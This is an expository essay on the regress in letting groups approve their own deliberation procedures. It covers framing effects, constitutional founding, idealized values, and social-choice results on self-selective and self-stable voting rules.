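# The Regress in Letting People Approve the Procedure That Elicits Their Approval

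## Letting people approve the rules of their own deliberation

A deliberation procedure is the full set of rules a group follows to discuss a question and reach a conclusion. The rules cover who takes part, what they may discuss, what information they receive, who runs the discussion, how the group decides and when it stops. Juries, town meetings and citizens' assemblies all have such rules. Because the rules affect the conclusion, whoever writes them has some influence over a decision that ought to belong to the group. One remedy is to let the people concerned choose the rules, or at least approve them. But that choice also requires a procedure, and somebody has to decide how to present the options. If the first set of rules needed the group's approval, the rules for approving it seem to need approval as well, and so on.

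The problem comes up in democratic theory, where deliberation about how to deliberate is called "meta-deliberation". In *Defending democracy against technocracy and populism*, Gaus, Landwehr and Schmalz-Bruns borrow Claus Offe's phrase "a tricky recursive logic" for the challenge democracies face in revising themselves. The problem also comes up in proposals to align AI systems with what people would endorse on reflection, since someone has to set the conditions for that reflection.

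### What a procedure consists of

The first rule to consider is who takes part. Many organised deliberations use a mini-public, a small group, usually drawn by lot, that deliberates on behalf of a larger population. A different draw brings in different opinions, and the mix of people also changes how each of them behaves. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker 2012) found that women had much less voice and authority in discussion than men, but that the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. A likely reason is that a rule requiring everyone's consent gives a small minority some leverage. According to *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay on the Social Science Research Council's site, the researchers randomly assigned people to groups of five and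 varied the number of women and the decision rule.

The direction of such effects is hard to guess in advance, so somebody who approves a membership rule may have a poor idea of what they are approving. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which 216 participants, in like-minded and mixed groups, divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved the allocations towards benchmarks of fairness, despite the common worry that talk will drive like-minded groups to extremes.

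The agenda fixes which options the group may consider and in what order. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew partly out of a meeting of a large flying club, which had to vote on the size and make-up of its fleet. It concludes that, within a range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control the decision. Suppose, for example, that three equal camps of members are choosing between fleets X, Y and Z. One camp ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. If everyone votes sincerely, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two camps to one. A chair who opens with X against Y and then sets the winner against Z gets Z. Opening with Y against Z gets X, and opening with Z against X gets Y. Although the members' preferences stay the same, whichever fleet the chair holds back for the second vote wins.

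Citizens' assemblies rarely vote through pairs like this, but the wording of their remit influences their proposals in a similar way. A narrow question about climate policy tends to produce proposals that a ministry can use, while an open one lets members challenge the ministry's assumptions.

In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, the sociologist Anicker (2023) examined the briefing materials for EuroPolis, a 2009 Deliberative Poll. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced information, bring them together to talk and then survey them again. EuroPolis brought 348 Europeans together to discuss migration and climate change. Independent experts drafted the briefing, other experts and politicians from every political group in the European Parliament revised it over three rounds, and a scientific advisory board approved the final version.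 Despite this care, Anicker counts 32 of the 33 arguments for and against policies on legal migration as being about costs, economic benefits or the needs of the labour market. Cultural integration got one sentence and a note that it was outside the scope of the materials. Anicker did not measure how far the briefing changed anyone's opinion, so its effect on the final survey is unknown. He does show that the arguments on both sides were almost all economic, and that the participants had not chosen this framing.

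The evidence on facilitation is more direct. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) ran an experiment in a politics course at Yale, where 107 students discussed in small groups how the course should assess them, then cast votes that bound the whole class. The students did not know they were in an experiment. In some groups the moderator stayed neutral. In others the moderator read three scripted statements in favour of one option, and nodded or shook their head as students spoke. With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement. Scripted support for it added 20.5 percentage points. That still left it short of a majority, but a shift that large would decide any close vote. The moderators also complained that the script had paralysed them.

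An even-handed rule can also affect how people vote. In some of the Yale groups, everyone had to have the chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, and each turn was limited to one minute. This raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points in the first vote, though Spada and Vreeland found no significant effect in the second. Anicker suspects that moderation also discourages argument itself, because participants address the moderator instead of each other, and a moderator who has to look neutral cannot treat a claim as right or wrong. He points to four EuroPolis groups that hardly argued at all, although other researchers had selected them for their differences of opinion. He offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since all four groups were moderated and cannot show what unmoderated ones would have done.

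The decision rule turns opinions into a result, so the same level of support can produce different results under different rules. California used to require a two-thirds majority for local votes on school bonds. Proposition 39, put to the state's voters in 2000, proposed lowering that threshold to 55%. Barbera and Jackson (2000) report in *Choosing How to Choose* that it passed with 53.4%, because a statewide proposition needed only a simple majority. A school bond with 53.4% support would have failed under both the old rule and the new one.

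The last thing to settle is when to stop. If opinion in a group is drifting, a vote on Saturday evening and a vote on Sunday afternoon can go different ways, so whoever calls the vote has some power over the result. This claim rests on ordinary reasoning, not on an experiment. The group must also decide what to do once more talk can take it no further. O'Flynn and Setälä, in *Meta-deliberation and decision-making*, call the discussion of that choice "meta-deliberation". The group could vote, draw lots or compromise, and these methods may give different answers.

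### Why organisers ask for approval

There is no neutral way to set these parts. In the SSRC essay *Disturbances Take Precedence*, the political scientist Claudia Landwehr argues that any way of making decisions in a democracy will favour some groups and interests over others, so its design must stay open to challenge. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* traces differences in mini-publics' recruitment, time, facilitation and information to the choices of the people behind each process. It also notes a growing concern that public bodies that commission a mini-public may steer it towards the outcome they want.

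Organisers have answers to this. Involve's *Myth*, a short reply by a British participation charity to the charge that those in power rig the agenda, points to advisory groups with experts from all sides of the debate and to publishing all the evidence online. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends an anonymous evaluation in which members judge, among other things, the range of information and the independence of the facilitators. These are sensible precautions, but EuroPolis also had reviewers from every side. A panel of opponents will notice a document that favours one of them, but is less likely to notice an assumption they all share. An evaluation by the members can catch more, but it comes after the procedure has already had its effect.

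Approval is meant to go further, by replacing the organiser's judgement with the participants' own. The case for it starts from the principle that people subject to a decision should be able to see themselves as its authors, which Gaus and colleagues describe as more or less uncontroversial. If that holds for decisions, it is hard to see why it should not also hold for the rules that shape them. An organiser can also answer complaints from the losing side much more easily if the participants agreed to the format.

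There is also a practical argument, which is that almost everyone has experience of group decisions, if only in a family or a sports club. For this reason, Landwehr expects in an essay for the SSRC that competence will be more evenly spread in talk about rules than in talk about policy. Landwehr (2014), in *Diagnosis without the Patient*, reports that citizens at a conference in Mainz were interested in procedural questions and able to answer them. So the obstacle is probably not an inability to judge procedures. But a conference about rules also needs rules of its own, and the participants' competence does not settle who should write them.

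### Endorsement, frames and levels

An *endorsement* is a person's expressed approval of an outcome or procedure, given under particular conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the same person might approve under some and refuse under others. Votes and signatures on forms are endorsements, but a private opinion that nobody has asked for is not.

A *frame* is a feature of how options are presented that does not change the options themselves. Wording is the most common example, but order, a default and the set of alternatives shown alongside an option can also act as frames. In the passages Anicker quotes, the EuroPolis briefing describes quota systems for immigration as "setting ceilings" and points systems as "attracting" workers, although both systems let some applicants in and keep others out. The briefing could equally have said that a points system turns away everyone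 who scores too low, without changing the system it described. The Yale moderators gave arguments as well as signals of approval, so their effect was not due to framing alone.

These choices can be sorted into *levels*. At level 1 people choose among outcomes, at level 2 they choose the procedure for level 1, at level 3 the procedure for level 2, and so on. In California, a vote on a school bond is at level 1, and the vote on Proposition 39 was at level 2. The rule that half the votes are enough to pass a proposition governed the vote on Proposition 39, and a decision to change that rule would be at level 3. Barbera and Jackson work with a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary business and one for changing the first. They note that one could add a further rule for amending the pair, then another for amending that, and that their model in effect uses the second rule for all higher levels.

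Letting people approve the rules of their own deliberation can lead to two kinds of regress. The *regress of authority* is the demand that whoever sets the rules at one level be authorised at the level above. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock saw this problem in 1962, when they asked how a society should pick the rule for making constitutional choices. "How is the rule itself chosen?" they wrote. Barbera and Jackson quote the passage and remark that the two then sidestepped the question. The *regress of framing* is the dependence of the choice at every level on how somebody presented the options at that level, so people might have answered differently if the question had been put differently.

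### One hundred residents and a bypass

An example makes this concrete. All its figures are invented.

A town's one hundred residents must decide whether to build a bypass. They first have to choose how to decide, using either an expert-briefed panel (E) or an open forum (O). The organiser does not want to impose either, so the organiser puts the choice to the residents and promises to follow the majority.

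When asked which of the two gives better-informed decisions, 65 residents choose E and 35 choose O. When asked which gives everyone a say, 45 choose E and 55 choose O. The majority changes with the question, although the panel and the forum stay the same. At least 20 residents must have switched from E to O between the two questions, and as many as 55 could have, since the totals require only 10 to have chosen E both times.

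A resident can consistently think that a panel is better informed and a forum more inclusive, and so give different answers to the two questions. The disagreement is also plausible, since a study of German citizens, summarised in SSRC's *Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, found several distinct conceptions of democracy, one of which favours institutions that insulate decision-making. The difficulty starts when the organiser treats either answer as the residents' choice of procedure. The town would appear to endorse the panel if asked the first question and the forum if asked the second, so the result depends on which question the organiser chose.

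The organiser could remove the most blatant steering by asking only "E or O?", without mentioning any merits. But the residents would still have to weigh information against inclusion, and the weight they give to each may depend on which option comes first on the ballot or on what last week's leaflet covered. The organiser could also ask both questions, but then the town would have two conflicting majorities, and somebody would have to supply a rule for combining them.

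The remaining option is to let the residents vote on which question to ask. This is a choice at level 3, and the organiser has to word that ballot as well. The wording might be "Which question will lead to a better-informed choice between the panel and the forum?" or "Which question will give everyone a say in the choice between the panel and the forum?" These are the same two frames as before, one level up. The first wording reminds residents of the value of information, so they may well pick the question about information, and the town then chooses the panel by 65 votes to 35. The second wording may lead to the forum in the same way. But the residents might prefer the same question however the ballot is worded, in which case its framing would make no difference at level 3. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people are any steadier about procedures than about outcomes.

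Even if every resident gave the same answer under any wording, at every level, that would resolve only one of the two regresses. People in the next village, who would get the traffic, could still ask who decided that these hundred residents should vote. Conversely, a town charter that everyone accepts might give the council the right to word the ballot, but the council would still have to pick one of the two questions.

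## The argument that no approval of the rules can come first

In the bypass example, every vote on how to decide needed another vote to set it up. A sceptic can turn this into a general four-step argument that approval never makes a procedure legitimate. A procedure is legitimate if the people subject to it, including those who lose, ought to accept its results.

1. A procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it endorse it.
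2. People always give their endorsement through some procedure, because somebody has to put the question, decide who may answer and count the answers.
3. What people endorse depends on this second procedure, including how its organiser frames the options.
4. So their endorsement counts only if the second procedure is legitimate too.

By step 1, the second procedure then needs an endorsement of its own. That takes a third procedure, to which the same steps apply.

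Step 1 extends the principle of authorship from decisions to rules. Step 2 follows almost directly from the definition of endorsement, since even a petition that nobody asked for has an author who chose the wording. Step 3 is a claim about how people behave, so it could be false. It also has to be fairly strong, because the sceptic needs cases where a different second procedure would have reversed the answer. If a new wording cuts support for the expert panel from 65 residents to 60, the panel still wins, and the losers cannot say that the wording decided the matter.

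Step 4 follows from the earlier steps only with the further assumption that an approval has no force if an illegitimate procedure produced it. This is plausible in extreme cases, such as a vote in which the chair threw away half the ballots. It is less obvious when voters received a slightly slanted leaflet, since their vote may still have some force.

### Why this regress is vicious

Some endless series are harmless. When a committee approves the minutes of its last meeting, the secretary records the approval in new minutes, which the next meeting has to approve. This goes on for as long as the committee exists, but the committee's first decision doesn't have to wait for the last set of minutes to be valid, because the minutes record a decision that is already in force.

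A club that admits only people whom an existing member has proposed can never get a first member, because each membership depends on an earlier one. The sceptic thinks that approval of procedures works the same way. Suppose a group chooses among outcomes by procedure P1, which it chose by procedure P2, and so on. Any real group has a limited history, so at some point it used a procedure that nobody had approved. Suppose that was P5. By step 1, P5 is illegitimate, so the vote that used it to approve P4 does not count, which makes P4 illegitimate as well. The same reasoning makes P3, P2 and P1 illegitimate, so the group's four rounds of voting on its rules have added no legitimacy.

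A group with an infinite past would have no unapproved first procedure, but the series of approvals would still not settle whether its procedures were legitimate. Each would be legitimate if the one used to approve it was, so it would be consistent to call all of them legitimate or none of them. Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, compares this to an old puzzle about knowledge. If belief C rests on belief B, and B rests on A, one can always ask what A rests on, and a sceptic concludes that no belief is justified.

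### Rousseau's lawgiver and the rule for choosing rules

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau starts from something close to step 1. The people have to obey the laws, so they ought to make them. He then asks how they could do this, and whether the body politic has any organ for declaring its will. His answer is a lawgiver, an outsider of exceptional wisdom who drafts the institutions but has no right to enact them. Rousseau notes that Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave his country laws, and that most Greek towns left the task to foreigners. The people still have to accept the draft in a free vote.

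Rousseau saw a difficulty with that vote. To recognise good laws, people need a public spirit that only good laws can give them, so "the effect would have to become the cause". His circle is about competence, while the sceptic's regress is about authority and framing, but the first approval causes the trouble in both. Rousseau's lawgiver tries to escape the circle by attributing the laws to the gods. This may win the vote, but it is also a good example of the sceptic's step 3, because people who would have rejected a stranger's draft might accept a divine command. Rousseau replies that tricks alone produce no lasting ties, and that only wisdom makes institutions endure. That defence relies mostly on the quality of the laws rather than on the vote.

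Two centuries later, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) approached the problem from economics in *The Calculus of Consent*, trying to explain when a rational person would let a group decide a matter instead of leaving it to private choice. That depends on the group's decision rule. Someone might accept a public road service if a majority had to approve each repair, but refuse if any one resident could order repairs at everyone's expense. But the group has to choose that rule too, which leads to what Buchanan and Tullock call "a problem of infinite regression".

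They avoid the regress by assuming unanimity at the highest level. If everyone has to agree to the constitution, no defeated minority can ask what gave the majority the right to decide. They offer this assumption mainly as a tool of analysis, for testing whether a change in the rules is an improvement, even if no actual state began with everybody's agreement.

Actual unanimity is hard to reach. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of the book, sets out the trade-off for one member of a group of N people. Let k be the number who must agree before the group acts. The member expects some cost C(k) from decisions that go against them. This cost falls as k rises and reaches zero when k = N, because the member can then veto anything. The cost of reaching agreement, D(k), rises with k, and does so steeply near unanimity, because each person's consent becomes indispensable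 and each can hold out for most of the gains. The member does best under the rule that minimizes C(k) + D(k), which in a large group will often mean a k well below N.

People could therefore agree unanimously on a constitution that provides for majority voting. But they would still have to reach that agreement, and according to the chapter, the time and effort needed might approach infinity in large groups. Agreeing on a constitution may be easier than agreeing on a road, because people know less about who will gain from long-term rules.

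Even if unanimous agreement took no time or effort to reach, it would leave open who counts as everyone. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any people who agree on something may act on it, from collective unanimity, under which the whole body politic must authorise any legitimate action. The essay attributes the collective kind to Buchanan and Tullock, at least implicitly. On that reading, the body politic needs a settled membership before its members can agree to anything.

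Somebody also has to draft the proposal. Suppose all one hundred residents would prefer either the expert panel or the open forum to no decision at all. They would unanimously approve whichever one the organiser proposed, but the organiser would still have picked the procedure.

### Founding a constitution

Frank Michelman, an American constitutional theorist, raised the regress as an objection to deliberative democracy, the view that laws get their legitimacy from free and fair public deliberation. He made the objection in several works, including *How Can the People Ever Make the Law?* (1997). In Zurn's reconstruction, it begins with a constitutional convention. A gathering cannot speak for the people just by claiming to. It needs membership rules that exclude nobody unjustifiably, and agenda and voting rules that share power equally. If asked how the people are to know that these rules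 are good enough, a consistent democrat has to say that the people should endorse them. But that endorsement also needs fair rules, and those rules need an earlier endorsement.

Requiring the people to approve only the fundamental laws, rather than every rule, makes the regress harder to avoid. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, an essay on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's book of that name, accepts that legislators, administrators and judges do much of the governing in a democracy. According to the essay, the test of self-government is a country's fundamental laws, which set up its institutions and define their powers. The demand for popular authorship is strongest for these laws, but a country that is writing them has the fewest legitimate rules to work with.

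Actual foundings have the same problem. Iraqis ratified their constitution by direct vote in October 2005, but Zurn points out that the occupying forces, through the Coalition Provisional Authority, had imposed the rules for the vote. The framers of the United States Constitution ignored the amendment procedure in the Articles of Confederation, which was still in force, and substituted their own. Slaves had no say in the ratification. If all later authority must come from that founding act, even an amendment that ends an exclusion is suspect, because it is adopted under procedures that the founding act set up.

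Nyberg (2026), in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, raises a similar objection to the US Constitution, but allows that authority could come from either democratic consent at the founding or workable ways for people to take part afterwards. The second source would let a constitution founded without that consent gain authority later, which the four steps rule out.

Contract theories hold that a state may coerce people because they have individually consented to its rule. In Zurn's account, the legal scholar Randy Barnett objects that a state that asks people to consent, or treats staying in the country as consent, already assumes it has the authority to do so, even though that authority is supposed to come from their consent.

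This version is purely a regress of authority and does not depend on framing. The sceptic can therefore skip step 3 and reach step 4 by pointing out that anyone who runs a vote already claims authority.

In a blog post, *On the Legitimacy of a Legal System*, Barnett adds that some people's consent can never explain how others come to be bound. He credits this challenge to Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American anarchist, and makes an exception for voluntary associations such as churches, which do have unanimous consent. Barnett accepts the regress as an objection to consent theories but still holds that laws can bind. Barnett (2003) argues that when lawmaking procedures give adequate assurance that the laws are not unjust, people have a duty to obey them, though other considerations can override it.

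### One person choosing how to reflect

A similar problem arises when one person tries to work out what to value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealisation procedure. The procedure might be learning all the relevant facts, or having many copies of oneself argue and vote.

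It is hard to say which procedure counts. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would become an egoist and approve of the change. One could call this insight or brainwashing, and there is no independent truth to check either description against, because on this view the procedure determines what the person's values are.

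Carlsmith considers three ways to specify the procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have after idealisation. Full information is the best candidate for the first. Knowing everything would correct mistakes about means, such as caring for a "puppy" that is really an unconscious robot. But it would not settle what people should want when their ends conflict, and the order in which they learned the facts might change the attitudes they ended up with.

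A being with full information would also be very different from the person it started as. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to have their dog put down should consult a godlike mind that was once that dog. Any further condition on the procedure, such as empathy or a cool head, is a value judgement that needs its own defence.

Appealing to the person's actual attitudes is the closest parallel to letting a group approve its rules. Carlsmith first objects that these attitudes can conflict. Someone torn between two ways of reflecting would need another procedure to choose between them. He compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to "vote on it using the best procedure".

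People's attitudes to procedures may also vary with circumstances. The procedure that a man called Bob favours might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he read certain books. If asked which of these situations best represented his real plan, he might give an answer that depended on the same things. The regress of framing can therefore arise within one person. Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility and allows that Bob's preferences might prove stable.

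Even a settled preference about procedures is only one attitude among many. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she did not. An idealisation procedure that follows her wish will remove the spiteful desire. But both are desires, and giving priority to the one about her own desires requires an argument.

If a person's preference determines the procedure, they also cannot be wrong about it. Carlsmith thinks this misdescribes how people reflect, because someone who finds that their favourite method would make them give up something they cherish may reasonably start to doubt the method. He doesn't think that appealing to idealised attitudes solves the problem either. He argues that this is either circular or requires only that a procedure lead people to approve of it, which he considers too easy a test to pass.

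The objections about conflict and variation apply to groups almost unchanged. The hundred residents disagreed about procedures, and their majority changed with the question. The objection about priority is weaker for groups. People who disagree about a bypass will have to live together whoever wins, and each side gains from the other's promise to accept the result. This gives them a reason to settle the rules first, which Harriet lacks because she has nobody to exchange such a promise with.

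Whether a group's choice becomes immune to criticism depends on how hard it is to undo. A town might review its charter every year, but the US Constitution protected the international slave trade from federal prohibition for twenty years and, as Zurn notes, did not allow that protection to be amended.

The regress of authority is mostly a problem for groups, because a majority that picks a procedure binds the minority, while a person who picks a poor way to reflect on their own values binds nobody else. Groups do have one advantage in that many of their questions are partly factual. The residents could check whether panels or forums had better predicted how earlier roads affected traffic. That would give them a reason other than a vote to trust one of the two, though they would still have to decide how much weight to give to noise in the next village.

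### Where the rival answers break the chain

The argument assumes that people approve a procedure by using a different one. If a group uses majority rule to vote on majority rule, and majority rule wins, there is no further procedure to ask about. This stops the regress by making the approval circular, so anyone who gives this answer has to explain why approval of a rule under that same rule should count.

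A different answer is that the first step does not need endorsement. Most groups already have habits that nobody chose, such as a show of hands, and they could start from these and correct them later. P5 would then need no approval, so the collapse from P5 down to P1 would never begin. Zurn's reply to Michelman and Barnett is an answer of this kind, since he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree that a system can gain over time.

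Barnett's own answer is to reject step 1. Endorsement is not the only source of legitimacy if a procedure can be legitimate because it protects people's rights or tends to reach good decisions. But people also disagree about rights and about which decisions are good, so a defender of this answer has to say who applies the standard.

The sceptic also assumes that the group must choose a single procedure. The town could instead run both the panel and the forum, and build the bypass only if both support it. The residents would then not have to choose between the two, although someone would still have to decide to use these two and require both to agree.

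Step 3 holds only if the choice of procedure changes the result, and the last answer is that it does not. If the panel and the forum would both reject the bypass, the result is the same whichever of them the residents choose and however the organiser words the ballot. This is *regress convergence*, where all the available rules at some level lead to the same final outcome. It removes the complaint about framing but not Barnett's complaint about authority, since the residents may still deny that anyone had the right to put the matter to a vote.

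A vote on the rules can also change nothing even when the rules would give different outcomes. Barbera and Jackson consider voters who already know which outcome they want and use the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing the threshold. Suppose the town requires 60 votes for both. If 55 residents want the bypass, it fails, and they can't lower the threshold to 55 because that also takes 60 votes. If 65 want it, it passes, and the other 35 are too few to raise the threshold. California's voters avoided this deadlock because they needed a smaller majority to change the rule than to pass a bond.

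## Procedures that would choose themselves

The sceptic's argument works only if each level requires a new procedure. A procedure that chose itself would end the regress, because the group could use it at every higher level too. In mathematical terms, it would be a fixed point of the choice, meaning an input that is returned unchanged.

That helps only if such a procedure exists. If several exist, the group needs some other way to decide which one to use. Even if there is exactly one, people who object to it may not care that it chose itself. For voting rules, economists have fairly definite answers about whether such rules exist and how many there are, but their theorems do not settle whether choosing itself makes a rule legitimate.

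### Voting on voting rules

Whether a rule would choose itself depends on how people would vote on rules. Economists usually assume that people care only about outcomes. Under this assumption, a resident who wants the bypass prefers any rule that leads to it over any rule that doesn't, and is indifferent between two rules that lead to it. So each person's ranking of the outcomes determines their ranking of the rules.

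Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example with five voters and four options. Three voters rank the options x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, which is x. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives four points to their favourite, then three, two and one to the others in order, and y wins with 17 points to 14 for x.

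Now suppose the five use the Borda rule to choose between these two rules. Three prefer plurality, because it gives them x, and two prefer Borda. With two candidates, a first place is worth two points and a second place one, so plurality beats Borda by 8 points to 7. Plurality can also lose under its own count. In another example from the paper, x wins under plurality with only two first places, while the other three voters all prefer y, the Borda winner, to x. A plurality vote between the two rules would therefore choose Borda by 3 votes to 2.

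A rule that chooses itself on one occasion hasn't shown much either. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, describe nineteen voters with these rankings:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

Plurality picks d. A run-off between the two options with the most first places, d and c, picks c. The Borda rule picks a. The Condorcet rule picks any option that beats each of the others head to head, so it picks b. If the options are the rules themselves, with a as the Borda rule, b as the Condorcet rule, c as the run-off and d as plurality, each rule picks itself.

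Each voter ranks the four rules exactly as they rank the four options, with the name of each option replaced by the rule that picks it. If a rule's result doesn't depend on names, it will therefore pick the rule that replaced its original winner, which is itself. All four rules choose themselves in this way, but each would give the nineteen voters a different outcome.

If somebody removes plurality and the run-off from the menu, the Borda rule no longer chooses itself. Ten of the nineteen voters prefer b to a, so ten prefer the Condorcet rule to Borda. With only two candidates, Borda follows the majority, so it chooses the Condorcet rule. The voters' preferences haven't changed, so whoever writes the menu controls whether Borda passes the test. A rule would have to choose itself from any menu to remove that control.

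### Koray's theorem

The economist Semih Koray worked out which rules can choose themselves in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000). He considered rules that handle any number of options and always produce a single winner, and put two mild conditions on them.

A *neutral* rule ignores the names of the options. If every voter swaps "bypass" and "no bypass" on their ballot, the result swaps too. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for change is not neutral, because it favours the status quo. A *unanimous* rule picks any option that everybody ranks first.

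A neutral rule is *universally self-selective* if it would choose itself from every finite menu of neutral rules that includes it, whatever the voters' rankings. Two rules often lead to the same outcome, which leaves voters indifferent between them, but each ballot must still list them in some order. The test is lenient because a rule passes if it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking these ties.

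Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is *dictatorial*, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is self-selective because, if Ann is the dictator, no other rule on the menu can give her a better outcome than the favourite she already gets, so she can choose her own dictatorship again.

Showing that nothing else passes takes more work. Suppose a self-selective rule F picks x from a long list of options. Take any shorter list that still includes x, and make a menu of rules, one for each option on the shorter list, with F as the rule that picks x. The ballots on this menu are the ballots on the shorter list with new names. F has to choose itself from the menu, and its choice doesn't depend on names, so it also has to choose x from the shorter list. Removing losing options therefore never changes F's winner,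 a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda rule lacks this property. In the five-voter example, y wins when z and w are on the ballot, but x wins when they are removed.

This property makes F's pairwise choices form a consistent ranking. Suppose F picks x over y, and y over z. From all three it must pick x, because picking y or z would contradict one of those choices. It therefore also picks x over z.

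The last part of the proof follows Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Call a set of voters decisive if F's result matches their preference whenever they all prefer one option to another and everyone else prefers the reverse. Because F is neutral and ignores irrelevant alternatives, a set that wins on one pair of options wins on every pair. Koray and Slinko show that for any single voter, either that voter or all the others together must be decisive. If the others are decisive, a preference cycle like the flying club's yields a smaller decisive set.

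We can split the decisive set into two camps. Suppose one camp ranks three options X, Y, Z, the other ranks them Y, Z, X, and everyone outside the set ranks them Z, X, Y. Both camps prefer Y to Z, so F ranks Y above Z. F must also rank X and Y. If it ranks Y above X, only the Y, Z, X camp agrees, so that camp is decisive. If it ranks X above Y, then it also ranks X above Z, and only the X, Y, Z camp agrees with that, so that camp is decisive. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the argument leaves a single decisive voter, and unanimity ensures that this voter also wins when some of the others agree with them.

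The argument needs at least three options, because two options cannot form a cycle. It also shows that self-selection doesn't identify a unique rule. A town of one hundred residents has one hundred possible dictatorships, and each would choose itself.

### Easier tests

A self-selective rule has to beat every neutral rival, including ones that nobody would propose. Koray and Slinko think this makes the test too hard to be useful. They let a constitution exclude some rivals in advance, and their main example admits only Pareto efficient rules, which never pick an option if everyone prefers another.

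With at least three voters, and enough rival rules to cover every efficient option, only two kinds of rule would choose themselves: dictatorship and the "Pareto antidictatorship", which singles out one voter and picks the efficient option that voter likes least. Koray and Slinko say in the antidictatorship's favour that its result is always efficient, depends on everyone's ranking and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

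It is hard to imagine a group adopting this rule, and it may give the singled-out voter more power than it seems to. In the flying club, all three fleets are efficient because each is some camp's favourite. Suppose the rule singles out Ann, a member of the camp that ranks the fleets X, Y, Z. If she votes honestly, the club gets Z. If she reverses her ranking while the rest of her camp vote as before, the club gets X, her real favourite.

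Hermida-Rivera and Kerman relax the test in a different way. They point out that countries usually compare their voting rule with a single rival. Swiss voters chose proportional representation over a majoritarian system in 1918, New Zealanders replaced first-past-the-post in 1993, and British voters kept it in 2011. So a rule might need to choose itself only when it is compared with one rival at a time.

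This makes no difference, because a neutral rule passes the two-rule test if and only if it passes Koray's. For every losing option y, some neutral rule picks y. If F has to beat that rule, F must choose its own winner over y when those are the only two options. This holds for every losing option, which is enough to imply independence of irrelevant alternatives, so F must again be dictatorial.

Restricting the voters' preferences works better. Suppose there is always an option that more than half of the voters prefer to each of the others. The Condorcet rule picks that option, so a majority always prefers it to any rival rule with a different outcome. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that, under this assumption, the Condorcet rule is the only self-selective rule that is neutral, unanimous and *anonymous* (treating all voters alike).

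That is a good result for the fixed-point answer because it gives exactly one rule and no dictator. It covers every yes-or-no question on which nobody is indifferent and the vote isn't tied. But the flying club has no option of this kind, and a group choosing its rules for the next twenty years can't know whether it will ever face such a cycle.

Rules can also use chance. In *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera (2025) looks for a rule that a society would keep if it used that same rule to decide on a replacement. The rule must also be efficient, treat voters and options alike, and never penalise an option for gaining support. Only uniform random dictatorship qualifies. The group draws one voter at random, and that voter's favourite wins. This is fair in that each voter is equally likely to be drawn, but if ninety-nine residents opposed the bypass and one wanted it, the town would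 have a 1% chance of building it. Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that wants stability and accepts these principles must either use this rule or decide on changes to its voting rule with a different one.

### Rules that nobody can vote out

Barbera and Jackson propose a weaker condition than self-selection. They call a rule *self-stable* if a group that uses it to decide whether to replace it would keep it. Being the status quo gives the existing rule an advantage that Koray's neutrality condition excludes.

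In their model, a group of n people votes on proposals for change, and a rule is a quota s, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. U_i(s) is how much voter i expects to benefit from quota s. A quota s is self-stable if no other quota has enough supporters to win a vote held under s, meaning that for every other quota s′, fewer than s voters have U_i(s′) > U_i(s).

People choose the quota before they know what proposals will come up. Each voter supports a proposal with some probability, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side.

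In a ten-voter example of the model, four voters are cautious and support a proposal with probability 0.01, while six are reformers and support it with probability 0.99. If exactly three people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, so any given reformer has slightly under a one-half chance of being among them and would prefer that three votes not be enough. With four supporters, the chance rises to nearly two thirds, so the reformer wants four votes to be enough. The reformers' best quota is therefore 4, and similar reasoning gives 8 for the cautious voters. The further a quota is from a voter's best one, in either direction, the less that voter likes it.

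A simple majority of ten is six votes. The six reformers prefer a quota of 4 and have the votes to adopt it, so majority rule is not self-stable. But 4 is not self-stable either, because the four cautious voters can then raise the quota to 8. The quota can stay at 8, since the six reformers would need eight votes to lower it. A group could therefore start with majority rule and end up needing eight votes for everything, because the majority first used its power to make change easier. Barbera and Jackson do not model how groups move between rules, but each of these steps would be allowed.

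A quota of 7 also survives, because neither the six who want it lower nor the four who want it higher are a large enough group to change it. The reformers can vote out 5 as well as 6. Everyone prefers 4 to anything lower and 8 to anything higher, so any quota below 4 or above 8 would be voted out unanimously. The only self-stable quotas are therefore 7 and 8.

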